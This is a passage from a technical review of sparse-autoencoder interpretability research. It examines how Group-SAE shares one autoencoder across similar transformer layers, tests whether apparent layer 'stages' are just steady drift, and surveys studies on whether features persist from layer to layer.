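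Suppose an analyst groups these layers from the bottom up and allows a difference of no more than 0.25 between the first and last layer in each group. The groups are layers 1–2, 3–6, 7–14 and 15–30. Every layer does the same thing, but the grouping makes the network look as if it has a few specialised early layers and a long, uniform late stage.

### What a real boundary would look like

In the first null model, layers are always more alike the closer together they are. This rule fails at a sharp boundary. Suppose most layers add a vector with $r = 0.1$ but one adds a vector with $r = 1$. The distance between two layers three steps apart on the same side of the large update is 0.055. The distance between the activations just before and just after that update is 0.25, even though only one layer separates them.

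A fairer baseline uses the size of each layer's update in the real model. If layer $k$ adds a vector of relative length $r_k$, perpendicular updates would give

$$\cos(h_a,h_b) = \prod_{k=a+1}^{b}\big(1+r_k^2\big)^{-1/2}$$

An analyst can subtract this prediction from the measured cosine for every pair of layers, so that a smooth change in update size no longer looks like a stage. If layers remain more alike than predicted within a run, and less alike across its edge, that would be evidence that the relationship between their updates changes at the boundary.

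The boundary should also stay in place when the analyst uses different texts, leaves out the inputs whose activations have the largest norms, or removes the largest coordinates. It should appear under other similarity measures too. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), for example, checks CKA against the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which matches two sets of points by the distances within each set and does not assume shared coordinates. A boundary that reflects the task should reappear at a similar relative depth when the model is retrained from new starting weights, even if the directions differ.

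Finally, something the layers do should change at the same place. The last layer of many language models meets this condition. Its output is far from the activations below it, and Men and colleagues found that deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Perplexity rose to only 7.65 when they deleted just the layer's attention part, but to 12.35 when they deleted just its MLP. They suggest that this MLP acts as part of the final step that chooses a token. Both kinds of evidence also support the clusters in fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT.

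The midpoint of a next-token model is a harder case, because layers can change function there without a clear change in the distances between them. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in Llama 3.1 70B switched around the middle from mostly opposing the existing residual stream to mostly reinforcing it. If each update is 0.3 times as long as the stream and its cosine with the stream changes from −0.3 to 0.3, the angular distance between neighbouring layers falls only from 0.097 to 0.082. An analyst who groups layers by distance could easily miss this change and group layers that erase content with layers that strengthen it.

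## What happens when one sparse autoencoder serves several layers?

The Group-SAE method groups a model's layers by angular distance and trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per group. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) first described it in a preprint, *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, with results for one small model. In the final version, published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Ghilardi and colleagues cover three models and make more modest claims.

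Before that, the three researchers and Jaehyuk Lim had shown that an SAE trained at one layer of a model can be the starting point for training one at an earlier or later layer. This transfer still produces a separate SAE for every layer, and further training can change the copied weights. In Group-SAE, the same weights have to work for every layer in the group, and the SAE receives each activation without its layer number.

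### From distances to groups

The final version uses Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, next-token models with 12, 24 and 16 layers. Ghilardi and colleagues form the groups as follows:

1. Run 10 million tokens of the model's training text through it and record the residual stream after every layer.
2. Average the angular distance between each pair of layers over these tokens.
3. Set the last layer aside, because it is far from all the others.
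4. Start with every remaining layer as a group of its own. Merge the two closest groups, then the next two, and keep a record of the groups at each step.
5. Calculate a score called AMAD for each number of groups, and choose the smallest number that scores below 0.2.

Step 4 needs a distance between groups as well as between layers. Ghilardi and colleagues use complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two most dissimilar members:

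$$D(X,Y) = \max_{x\in X,\;y\in Y} d(x,y)$$

To add layer 3 to a group containing layers 1 and 2, for example, the program checks its distance from layer 1 as well as its shorter distance from layer 2. This prevents groups in which each layer is close to the next but the first and last are far apart. Complete linkage does not require groups to consist of neighbouring layers, but in all three models they did.

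The clustering saves a lot of trial and error. There are 252 ways to cut 11 layers into six runs, and 319,770 ways to cut 23 layers into nine. Training SAEs for every possibility would take far more compute than the method could save.

AMAD stands for average maximum angular distance. It takes the largest distance within each group and averages these over the $G$ groups:

$$\mathrm{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\;\max_{i,j\in g} d(i,j)$$

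If three groups have largest distances of 0.30, 0.18 and 0, the AMAD is 0.16. The zero would belong to a group with a single layer.

To set the threshold, Ghilardi and colleagues trained Group-SAEs for every possible number of groups in each model and compared their performance with the AMAD. Reconstruction worsened more quickly once the AMAD exceeded about 0.2. Someone with a new model could therefore choose the number of groups from the distances alone, before training any SAEs. But the threshold comes from the same three models as the published results, so those results don't test it independently. A tiny difference in AMAD can also change the number of groups chosen. In Pythia-410M, eight groups have an AMAD of 0.202 and nine have 0.187, so the rule requires a ninth SAE because eight groups exceed the threshold by 0.002.

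### What sharing saves and what it costs

Each SAE has 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions (12,288 for Pythia-160M) and uses the 128 most active ones for each reconstruction. An extra term in the training loss brings latents that have stopped firing back into use. Ghilardi and colleagues trained every SAE on 1 billion activations. For a group, they drew these at random from the group's layers, so each layer supplied about 500 million in a group of two and about 250 million in a group of four. If a Group-SAE reconstructs a layer less well than a dedicated SAE does, the cause may be the shared dictionary or the smaller amount of data from that layer.

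The cost has two parts. Running the model to collect activations costs $A$, however many SAEs there are, and training each SAE costs $T$. The saving from using $G$ SAEs instead of $L$ is therefore

$$\Delta(G) = 1 - \frac{A+G\,T}{A+L\,T}$$

For Pythia-1B, one SAE per layer costs 12.48 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and the Group-SAEs cost 5.77 × 10¹⁸, a saving of 53.7%.

The published savings may be slightly overstated because the groups leave out the last layer. If the baseline includes an SAE for that layer, as the formula suggests, a fair comparison would add one to the grouped set too. The last column of the table makes this correction, using the published totals.

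| Model | Layers grouped | Groups | Published saving | Saving with an SAE for the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 42.5% | about 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 53.3% | about 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 53.7% | about 48% |

Ghilardi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the relative change in cross-entropy (ΔCE). ΔCE is the percentage by which the model's error at predicting the next token changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Compared with one full-size SAE per layer, grouping raised the FVU by about 0.015 and ΔCE by about 0.62 percentage points. Performance on downstream tasks was comparable.

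Interpretability scores hardly changed either. To score each SAE, the researchers picked 64 of its latents at random. For each latent, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, ten text passages that activated the latent and ten random ones, and the model wrote an explanation, such as "words related to football positions". The same model then used the explanation to predict which sentences, and which tokens within a sentence, would activate the latent. An explanation scores well if these predictions are right.

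Such scores are a fairly weak test of whether latents reflect what the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes work in which SAEs trained on randomised models got, in several settings, similar aggregate scores to those trained on real models. Still, the unchanged scores show that sharing an SAE across layers did not make the sampled latents noticeably harder to explain.

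### How much do the boundaries matter?

If the groups reflect real divisions in the network, moving their boundaries should make the results worse. Ghilardi and colleagues compared their groups with the same number of evenly spaced groups, and with a separate, smaller SAE for every layer. All three setups used the same amount of computation. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | 160M: FVU | 160M: ΔCE | 410M: FVU | 410M: ΔCE | 1B: FVU | 1B: ΔCE |
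|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by distance | 0.108 | 6.01 | 0.138 | 5.94 | 0.182 | 6.43 |
| Evenly spaced groups | 0.114 | 5.40 | 0.145 | 6.01 | 0.189 | 6.63 |
| A smaller SAE for every layer | 0.115 | 7.37 | 0.146 | 7.10 | 0.188 | 8.10 |

Grouping layers by distance gives an FVU 0.006 or 0.007 lower than evenly spaced groups in every model, which is nearly half of the 0.015 that grouping adds. Evenly spaced groups do no better than the smaller SAEs, so the whole advantage of distance-based groups over the smaller SAEs depends on where the boundaries lie.

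The results differ for ΔCE, where even spacing is clearly better in Pythia-160M, slightly worse in the other two models, and marginally lower on average (6.01 against 6.13). Both kinds of grouping do much better than the smaller SAEs. FVU counts all variance equally, while ΔCE depends on the parts of the activation that the model uses for its predictions. The choice of group boundaries may therefore mainly affect how well the SAE reconstructs content that matters little for the next token. The table gives single values with no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

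The groups chosen by distance are also similar to those from an even division. In Pythia-160M, the groups chosen by distance are layers 1–2, 3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 and 10–11. Any even division of 11 layers into six groups also gives five pairs and a single layer, so only the position of the single layer can differ. If the even division leaves layer 1 alone, the two groupings share four of their five pairs. In Pythia-1B, the groups chosen by distance contain 2, 3, 4, 2, 2 and 2 layers, whereas an even division has three groups of three and three of two. A tougher test would compare the chosen groups with bad ones, such as a group of six layers alongside several single layers.

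### Stages or steady drift in Pythia-160M

Ghilardi and colleagues describe runs of similar layers in the distances, which motivate the grouping. Their tables give the groups and the AMAD for every value of $G$, which is enough to check this. Multiplying the AMAD by the number of groups gives the sum of the largest distances. With ten groups, the AMAD is 0.019 and the only pair is layers 1–2, so these two layers are about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 apart. With nine groups, the sum is 9 × 0.044 = 0.40. The one new pair is layers 4–5, so their distance is about 0.40 − 0.19 = 0.21.

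Continuing this way gives the largest distance within each group the clustering formed, accurate to about 0.01. The last column of the table shows the predictions of the perpendicular-update null model, which has no stages, if neighbouring layers are always 0.20 apart.

| Layers | Largest distance | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4–5 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 6–7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10–11 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
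| 8–9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1–3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4–7 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 8–11 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1–7 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1–11 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The null model has one adjustable parameter, and its predictions come within 0.03 of the measured value for every group with three or more layers. Its largest error is for layers 8 and 9, which are further apart than it predicts. Pythia-160M therefore looks much more like a network that changes steadily from layer to layer than one that changes in stages. The AMAD also falls smoothly as the number of groups increases, from 0.450 with one group to 0.372 with two, 0.314 with three, 0.267 with four and 0.231 with five. These figures cover only the groups that the clustering formed, so a boundary between stages could still appear in the complete set of distances.

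Steady drift across the layers would leave no natural places for boundaries, which would explain why even spacing works nearly as well. The position of some boundaries may depend mostly on the order of the merges. For example, layers 8 and 9 are the least similar of the five pairs, and the program joined them after it had already paired layer 7 with layer 6 and layer 10 with layer 11. A slightly smaller distance between layers 7 and 8 early in the process could have produced different pairs.

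The distances also show that neighbouring layers in this model are not especially similar. An angular distance of 0.20 is an angle of 36 degrees, and 0.25 is 45 degrees. One SAE can still serve two such layers with a modest loss in performance, which is more surprising than if their activations were almost identical.

Single-layer groups lower the AMAD because they count as zero. The AMAD for six groups is 0.179, below the threshold of 0.2, but this includes a zero for layer 3, and the five pairs alone average 0.215. Weighting each group by its number of layers would give 0.195, just below the threshold. A stricter rule, that no two layers in a group can be more than 0.2 apart, would exclude at least the pairs 8–9 and 10–11. But the 0.2 threshold was inferred from how performance varied with the average across groups, so it may not be the right limit for any single group.

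Dividing a model into three groups, as the sequence of surface, syntax and semantics would suggest, fails the criterion by a wide margin:

| Model | Best three groups found by the clustering | AMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1–3, 4–7, 8–11 | 0.314 |
| Pythia-410M | 1–7, 8–16, 17–23 | 0.353 |
| Pythia-1B | 1–5, 6–9, 10–15 | 0.309 |

The boundaries are roughly a third and two-thirds of the way through, which is also where they would fall if the drift across layers were steady. Even if a model had three such stages, the layers within each would be too far apart by this standard to share an SAE.

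None of the Group-SAE experiments tests whether the groups that do pass correspond to levels of abstraction. Angular distance compares directions, FVU and ΔCE measure reconstruction, and the interpretability test scores explanations the same way whether they concern a punctuation mark or irony. The method would work the same way even if depth had no relation to abstraction. Testing the connection would require rating latents for abstraction and checking whether the ratings vary less within groups than between them.

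### Shared features or a divided dictionary?

A single SAE could reconstruct two layers well in two ways. The layers might share features, so that one latent detects plural nouns, for example, at both layer 4 and layer 5. Or the SAE might use half its latents for layer 4 and the other half for layer 5. The encoder does not receive the layer number, but it could distinguish the layers using any direction along which their activations consistently differ.

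Activations at two layers can be far apart because they use different features or because they use the same features in different amounts, and angular distance does not distinguish these cases. Suppose an activation at layer 4 consists entirely of a direction for plural nouns and one at layer 5 entirely of a direction for dates. The two are perpendicular, but a dictionary with both directions can reconstruct either activation, and both directions may be useful at both layers for other texts.

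The comparison with smaller SAEs is more helpful. The six Group-SAEs for Pythia-160M have 73,728 latents in total, or about 6,700 for each of the 11 layers. If the Group-SAEs divided their dictionaries completely between their layers, they should do no better than separate SAEs of about that size. The smaller SAEs are about that size because they take the same compute to train as the Group-SAEs.

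Group-SAEs did better than the smaller SAEs. Averaged over the three models, the FVU is 0.150 for the smaller SAEs and 0.143 for the Group-SAEs. It would be about 0.128 with a full-size SAE for every layer, estimated from the average increase in FVU due to grouping. Sharing therefore avoids about a third of the increase in FVU caused by shrinking the dictionaries. For ΔCE, the corresponding averages are 7.5, 6.1 and 5.5, in the same order, so sharing avoids about two-thirds of the increase. This is decent evidence that some latents are useful at more than one layer, especially those that affect the model's predictions.

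Ghilardi and colleagues also compared the directions in the dictionaries. For each latent $u_k$ in a single-layer SAE, they looked for the latent $v_l$ in the Group-SAE that points in the most similar direction, then averaged over all $m$ latents:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_l\,\cos(u_k,\,v_l)$$

The mean maximum cosine similarity averages how closely each latent in one dictionary matches its nearest latent in the other, so it depends on which dictionary comes first. Suppose the single-layer SAE has latents (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Group-SAE has (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Starting from the single-layer SAE, the highest similarities are 1 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.8. Starting from the Group-SAE, they are 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.9.

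The preprint started from the Group-SAE, while the final version started from the single-layer SAE. The final version's approach suits the question better because it shows whether the shared dictionary missed something that a dedicated one found. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari took the scores in their preprint as further support for shared features.

Interpreting the scores requires knowing what unrelated dictionaries would produce. A direction's best match among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14, so anything well above that is more than chance. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different starting weights would provide a useful upper reference, since they may not find identical directions either. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that finding the same latent in several dictionaries does not establish what it means.

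### How latents spread within a group

The most direct evidence of whether layers share latents is where those latents fire. Ghilardi and colleagues ran a million tokens of test text through the model and recorded how each latent's activations were distributed over the layers in its group. They did this for every Group-SAE in the partitions from one group up to the chosen number. The activations of a latent that serves all layers equally would be spread evenly across them, while a latent in a dictionary divided between layers would be active at only one.

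When one sparse autoencoder served a group of layers, its latents tended to peak at a particular layer but were also active at nearby ones. This agrees with earlier work on crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers at once. Latents were more spread out over their group in larger models than in smaller ones, and in early layers than in later ones.

The trend with size is encouraging for using the method on bigger models, but it is based on three models from one family. The sharper peaks in later layers are harder to reconcile with the idea that the upper half of a network mostly strengthens features already there. If the same features remained in the stream, we would expect latents to keep firing from layer to layer. However, the Pythia models here are much smaller than the Llama models in which Csordás and colleagues saw updates strengthen the stream.

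Latents that fired at the first or last layer of a group tended to be more specific to that layer. This looks like evidence of a boundary, but it could also be a side effect of cutting the network into groups. Suppose every feature lasts for exactly three layers, with a new one starting at each layer, so that the network has no boundaries at all. For a group covering layers 4 to 7, the picture would be:

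| Layers where the feature is present | Layers where the Group-SAE can detect it |
|---|---|
| 2–4 | 4 |
| 3–5 | 4–5 |
| 4–6 | 4–6 |
| 5–7 | 5–7 |
| 6–8 | 6–7 |
| 7–9 | 7 |

The features that seem specific to one layer are all at the edges of the group, although every feature spans the same number of layers. To avoid mistaking this edge effect for real specificity, an analyst could shift the group by one or two layers and check whether the seemingly specific latents stay at the same layers or move with the edges.

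A feature can still be present when its latent is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways SAEs can hide a feature. In splitting, several latents cover parts of one concept. In absorption, a specialised latent fires in place of a more general one. For example, a latent for "Paris" might fire instead of the latent for "city". If a general latent is active at layer 4 and a specialised one replaces it at layer 5, the distribution will make the feature look more specific to one layer than it is.

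### From the preprint to the final version

The 2024 preprint claimed a speedup of up to six times "without compromising the reconstruction quality and performance on downstream tasks". In the final version, the speedup is 1.7 to 2.2 times. Most of the difference comes from the number of groups. The preprint estimated the speedup by dividing the 11 remaining layers of Pythia-160M by the number of groups, so training with two groups would be 5.5 times as fast. The final version recommends six groups for that model. Its figures also include the time spent collecting activations, which grouping does not reduce.

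In the preprint, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari tried one to five groups and saw little difference between them. Even a single SAE for all 11 layers did not dramatically worsen the reconstruction, so the preprint had no rule for choosing the number of groups. In the final version, which tests more models and every possible number of groups, performance does depend on how far apart the layers are, so a distance threshold can be used to choose the number. The preprint's SAEs were also half as large and used learned thresholds to determine which latents were active, whereas those in the final version kept a fixed number active.

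The preprint has more detail on downstream tasks. The researchers tested whether the SAEs captured what Pythia-160M needs to choose the right name in a sentence, to pick a number greater than another, and to match a verb to its subject. They kept only the latents most important to a task, replaced the others with their average values, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

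Here $m(M)$ is the performance of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance with all latents replaced by their averages, and $m(C)$ is the performance with the important latents restored. If these are 4, 0 and 3, the faithfulness is 0.75.

Group-SAEs did about as well as single-layer SAEs on all three tasks, and sometimes slightly better. The most important 5% of active latents recovered 75% of baseline performance on average, and removing just the top ten severely reduced performance. The number of groups made no substantial difference here either. Three simple tasks may not be sensitive enough to show what an SAE loses by serving many layers, since such losses did appear in FVU and ΔCE in the final version.

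Human annotators tried to define 96 latents from the tokens that activated them and the tokens they promoted. Overall, the latents were about as interpretable as those of single-layer SAEs, but when many layers shared one SAE, more latents responded to several unrelated things. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari suggest interference as the cause. Some latents were still perfectly interpretable across all the model's layers.

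The motivation also changed between versions. The preprint starts from the observation that layers "often group together in learning task-specific representations", which is a claim about stages. The final version makes the weaker claim that nearby layers are similar, which fits the measured distances better.

### Beyond the Pythia models

Ghilardi and colleagues acknowledge that the final study is limited to one model family and one dictionary size. Both limits could affect the threshold. A larger dictionary might have room for more layers before reconstruction suffers, and other families may differ in how quickly their residual streams change. Larger models did not always need more groups. Pythia-410M needed nine and Pythia-1B only six, perhaps because the smaller model has more layers.

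Several later studies extend the idea by using similarity between layers in other ways, but they don't test the AMAD rule. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) presents RouteSAE, in which a single SAE covers layers 3 to 11 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A small network called a router scores these layers for each input and passes on only the activation from the highest-scoring one. A Group-SAE has to reconstruct activations from any layer in its group, whereas RouteSAE's router can select a layer that suits the SAE. The researchers also tried a weighted mixture of all the layers, which might capture features spread over several of them, but saw no clear benefit.

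*ReSAE* (2026) takes out what two layers have in common instead of sharing a dictionary between them. It predicts the activation at a later layer $b$ from an earlier one $a$ with a matrix $M$ and an offset $c$, and trains the SAE on the remainder:

$$r_b = h_b - (M h_a + c)$$

The SAE for layer $b$ then only has to describe what the earlier layer does not predict. The researchers applied this to four layers of Pythia-1.4B and to sets of layers four, six or eight apart in Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model. Unlike Group-SAE, the method can allow for a feature that changes direction between layers, if the change is linear. It still needs a separate SAE for each layer it covers.

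*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) uses the feature hierarchy more directly, to choose the size of each SAE. It trained one SAE for each layer of an eight-layer model, with three times as many latents as activation dimensions at layers 1–2, four times as many at layers 3–5 and five times as many at layers 6–8. The stated reason is that early layers capture lexical or syntactic patterns, while deeper ones hold more features and more abstract, entangled meanings. Layers in the same band share only this ratio. The Pythia results would suggest caution about sharing one SAE across a band, since two of the three bands contain three layers and neighbouring layers in a small model can differ greatly.

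Lamsiyah and colleagues group layer transfer, shared dictionaries and routing as ways to reduce training costs and reuse parameters. They think comparisons of these methods still have to establish what structure is preserved from one layer to another.

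## Do the same features persist from layer to layer?

A shared sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thousands of latents can hold separate entries for each layer it serves, and its reconstruction error need not reveal this. Imagine an SAE with four latents, which point along four perpendicular directions a, b, c and d, and two small networks with two layers each. In network 1, both layers represent plural nouns along a, dates along b, place names along c and colours along d. In network 2, layer 1 represents plural nouns along a and dates along b, while layer 2 represents plural nouns along c and dates along d. The same four latents reconstruct every activation in both networks perfectly:

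| | Latent active for a plural noun at layer 1 | Latent active for a plural noun at layer 2 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | a | a | 0 |
| Network 2 | a | c | 0 |

The error is zero in both cases, although only network 1 uses the same latent for plural nouns at both layers.

Whether the plural-noun feature persists in network 2 depends on what counts as the same feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, distinguishes two definitions. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues treats features at two layers as the same if they have the same direction. By that definition, the plural-noun feature disappears after layer 1 and a new one replaces it. The crosscoders introduced in the note treat features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, so the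 plural-noun feature persists and changes direction. Group-SAE relies on the definition based on direction.

### One autoencoder for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from all of a model's layers. They treated a token's activations at different layers as separate training examples, so a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples per token. Most tests used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and reconstructed each activation from the 32 most active ones. Training one took about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer on the same text, so the purpose was to study the layers together, not to save compute.

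The fraction of variance unexplained was between 0.08 and 0.11 for the Pythia models, but 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B. Leaving aside the last layer, the multi-layer SAE did about as well at each layer of the three smallest Pythia models as an SAE trained on that layer alone. A single-layer SAE did best on its own layer and worse on others.

The residual stream keeps earlier content by default, so Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active in the layers above. To test this, they turned each latent's activations into a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the share that falls on that layer is

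$$P(L=\ell \mid T=t,\,J=j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

If a latent's activations at four successive layers are 0, 3, 1 and 0, the shares are 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The variance of this distribution is zero for a latent that fires at only one layer, and it grows as the activations spread out. Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance for a single latent and token, for a single latent over many tokens, and over all latents and tokens together. Two ratios summarise the results:

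$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} \qquad\qquad R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J,T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid J)]}$$

$R_1$ would be 0 if every latent belonged to one layer and 1 if all latents had the same average layer. Over 10 million tokens, it was between 0.54 and 0.88, which suggests that layers share latents when all tokens are pooled. For a single token, though, a latent was typically active over a much narrower range of layers. $R_2$, which compares the spread for a single token with the latent's overall spread, was only about 0.01 to 0.10.

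A latent can fire at many layers overall and at only one for any given token. Take two latents in a six-layer model:

| | Layers where latent P fires | Layers where latent Q fires |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Token 2 | 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Token 3 | 6 | 2, 4, 6 |

Over the three tokens, both latents fire equally often at layers 2, 4 and 6, so the variance of the layer at which they fire is 2.67 for both. For a single token, the variance is 0 for P and 2.67 for Q, so $R_2$ is 0 for P and 1 for Q. The latents in the Pythia models were much more like P. For example, a latent for country names might fire at layer 1 on "France" but only at layer 4 on the last word of "South Korea", once attention has combined the two words.

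These ratios can make features look more short-lived than they are. If activity were spread evenly over 12 layers, the total variance would be 11.9, so an $R_1$ of 0.7 and an $R_2$ of 0.05 would give an average variance of about 0.42 for a single latent and token. A latent that fires equally at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25, and one that fires equally at three has 0.67. The result is therefore consistent with features that last two or three layers, although Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at only one layer for a given prompt. It is evidence against features that stay active along one direction through most of the network.

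The distributions that Ghilardi and colleagues calculated for Group-SAE also pool many tokens, so a latent that looked widely shared within a group may have been active at one layer for some tokens and at another layer for others. The shared dictionary would still be useful, because the same direction is used at several layers, but the feature would not have to persist from one layer to the next.

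A latent may also stop activating while its feature is still in the residual stream. The SAE keeps only the 32 most active latents, so new content from later layers can displace an older feature's latent. Lawson and colleagues mention updates that may grow larger, and changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer, as obstacles to finding meaningful features.

They tested the second explanation with a tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations towards the directions that the final layer uses. They applied it before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder, expecting latents to be active at more layers. Instead, $R_1$ fell to between 0.37 and 0.41. $R_2$ rose, but part of the rise may be arithmetic, because the denominator of $R_2$ is the numerator of $R_1$. The overall pattern did not change. However, a tuned lens is trained to make the model's prediction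 easier to read from each layer, which does not guarantee that it will give every feature the same direction at every layer.

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary contained several copies of each feature, one per layer. They measured the cosine between every pair of latents and compared the results with two artificial dictionaries. One was a set of random vectors, and the other was a smaller set of random vectors copied once per layer with added noise. The real dictionary had slightly more pairs of similar latents than the first but far fewer than the second. This rules out a large number of near-identical copies, but not a case like network 2 from the start of this section, where the two latents for plural nouns are perpendicular.

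Larger Pythia models had more similar activations in neighbouring layers and generally higher $R_1$. But the fraction of layers at which a latent often fired did not rise with model size, so whether there is a trend with size depends on the measure.

### Matching latents between separately trained SAEs

Researchers have also looked for corresponding latents in SAEs trained separately on each layer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, using public SAEs with 24,576 latents at each of the model's 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each latent's activations with those of every latent at the next layer.

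They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. Survival is not random, however. A latent for panic had a close counterpart at each of the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, whereas only 3% of latents would last those five steps if half survived each step at random.

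The 0.95 threshold came from a small experiment. One person judged whether pairs of latents had equivalent explanations, and a search used these judgments to find the correlation at which the answer changed. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and Balcells and colleagues found many of them inaccurate. With a lower threshold, more features would count as persistent. For example, a latent for long sequences of numbers at layer 8 has a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers at layer 9. This pair falls below the threshold, though the second latent looks like a more specific version of the first.

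Some new latents looked like combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues calculated how often an earlier latent was active when a later one was. When a layer-2 latent for lamb fired, two layer-1 latents had almost always fired too, one for animals such as sheep and one for the word "Lamb". This resembles a logical AND. Other cases resembled an OR, such as a general layer-1 latent for the word "Life" that almost always fired if either of two layer-0 latents for names containing the word did.

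Other latents became more specialised. A layer-2 latent responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court. Whether the layer-4 latent is more abstract depends on the definition, because it relies more on context than on the word itself but responds to a narrower range of inputs.

If a latent has no counterpart at the next layer, the next SAE may simply have failed to learn the feature. To check this, Balcells and colleagues searched that SAE's reconstruction error for the feature's direction. They found no sign of it and suggest that such features may split or merge with others. The test covers only the feature's direction in the earlier layer, so it would not find a feature whose direction had changed. The researchers also set earlier latents to zero and measured the effect on later ones. The effect tended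 to be larger between latents with higher correlations, but the relationship was weak.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents by their weights, without running any text through the model. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every latent at layer A with exactly one at layer B. In its simplest form it chooses the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert w_i^A - w_{\pi(i)}^B\rVert^2$$

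where each $w$ is a latent's direction multiplied by the threshold at which the latent fires. Activations grow longer with depth and the thresholds grow with them, so multiplying by the threshold takes this change in scale into account.

In tests of the method on Google's Gemma 2, a language model judged whether matched latents had the same meaning, possibly the same meaning or different meanings. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but the share began to rise after layer 10. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers.

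The failure in the early layers may come from the SAEs rather than from Gemma. The early-layer SAEs differed widely in how many latents were active at once, and matching improved with SAEs that were more similar in this respect. One-to-one matching also gives every latent a partner, even if its feature is new or has split in two.

Balagansky and colleagues then used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation from one layer, moved each latent's value to its partner at the next and decoded the result. Beyond layer 10, this hardly affected the model's performance, but passing on the earlier layer's SAE reconstruction unchanged worked about as well. The skip's success is therefore weak evidence that the matches are good, and mostly reflects how little one layer changes the residual stream.

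A later study from the same group traced where features come from within a layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers. They took each latent in the residual stream after a layer and found the latents with the most similar directions in the stream before that layer, in the MLP output and in the attention output. They then checked which of these were active on the same token:

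- If only the match in the earlier stream was active, the feature had probably passed through unchanged.
- If that match and one in the MLP or attention output were both active, the layer had probably processed an existing feature.
- If only the MLP or attention match was active, the feature was probably new.
- If none was active, the method could not explain where the feature came from.

The results from web text, children's stories, mathematics and computer code fell into roughly three ranges of depth. In layers 0 to 5, the origin of many features was unclear. In layers 6 to 15, the proportions of features from each origin were fairly stable. From layer 16 onwards, more features came from the preceding stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Later layers therefore seem to add fewer new features.

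In GPT-2 small, by contrast, turnover was highest in the later layers. The two studies used different models, and a layer of GPT-2 small is a larger share of its network than a layer of Gemma. They also used different standards for persistence. Laptev and colleagues required only that the most similar earlier latent be active on the same token, whereas Balcells and colleagues required almost perfect correlation over millions of tokens. A feature that became slightly more specific would probably count as persisting by the first standard but not by the second.

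Laptev and colleagues also removed the earlier latent to see whether the later one would switch off. Removing the closest match did this more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so similarity of direction gives some information about causation. The researchers also used the matches to control the model. Weakening related latents at many layers suppressed a theme, such as scientific concepts, better than weakening only the latents they had started from. Strengthening a theme in the same way made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

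Random variation in SAE training affects all of these comparisons, so some of the apparent turnover in features could come from the SAEs rather than the model. Lindsey and colleagues raise a similar concern about grouping latents after training, and propose learning the shared features during training instead.

### Crosscoders

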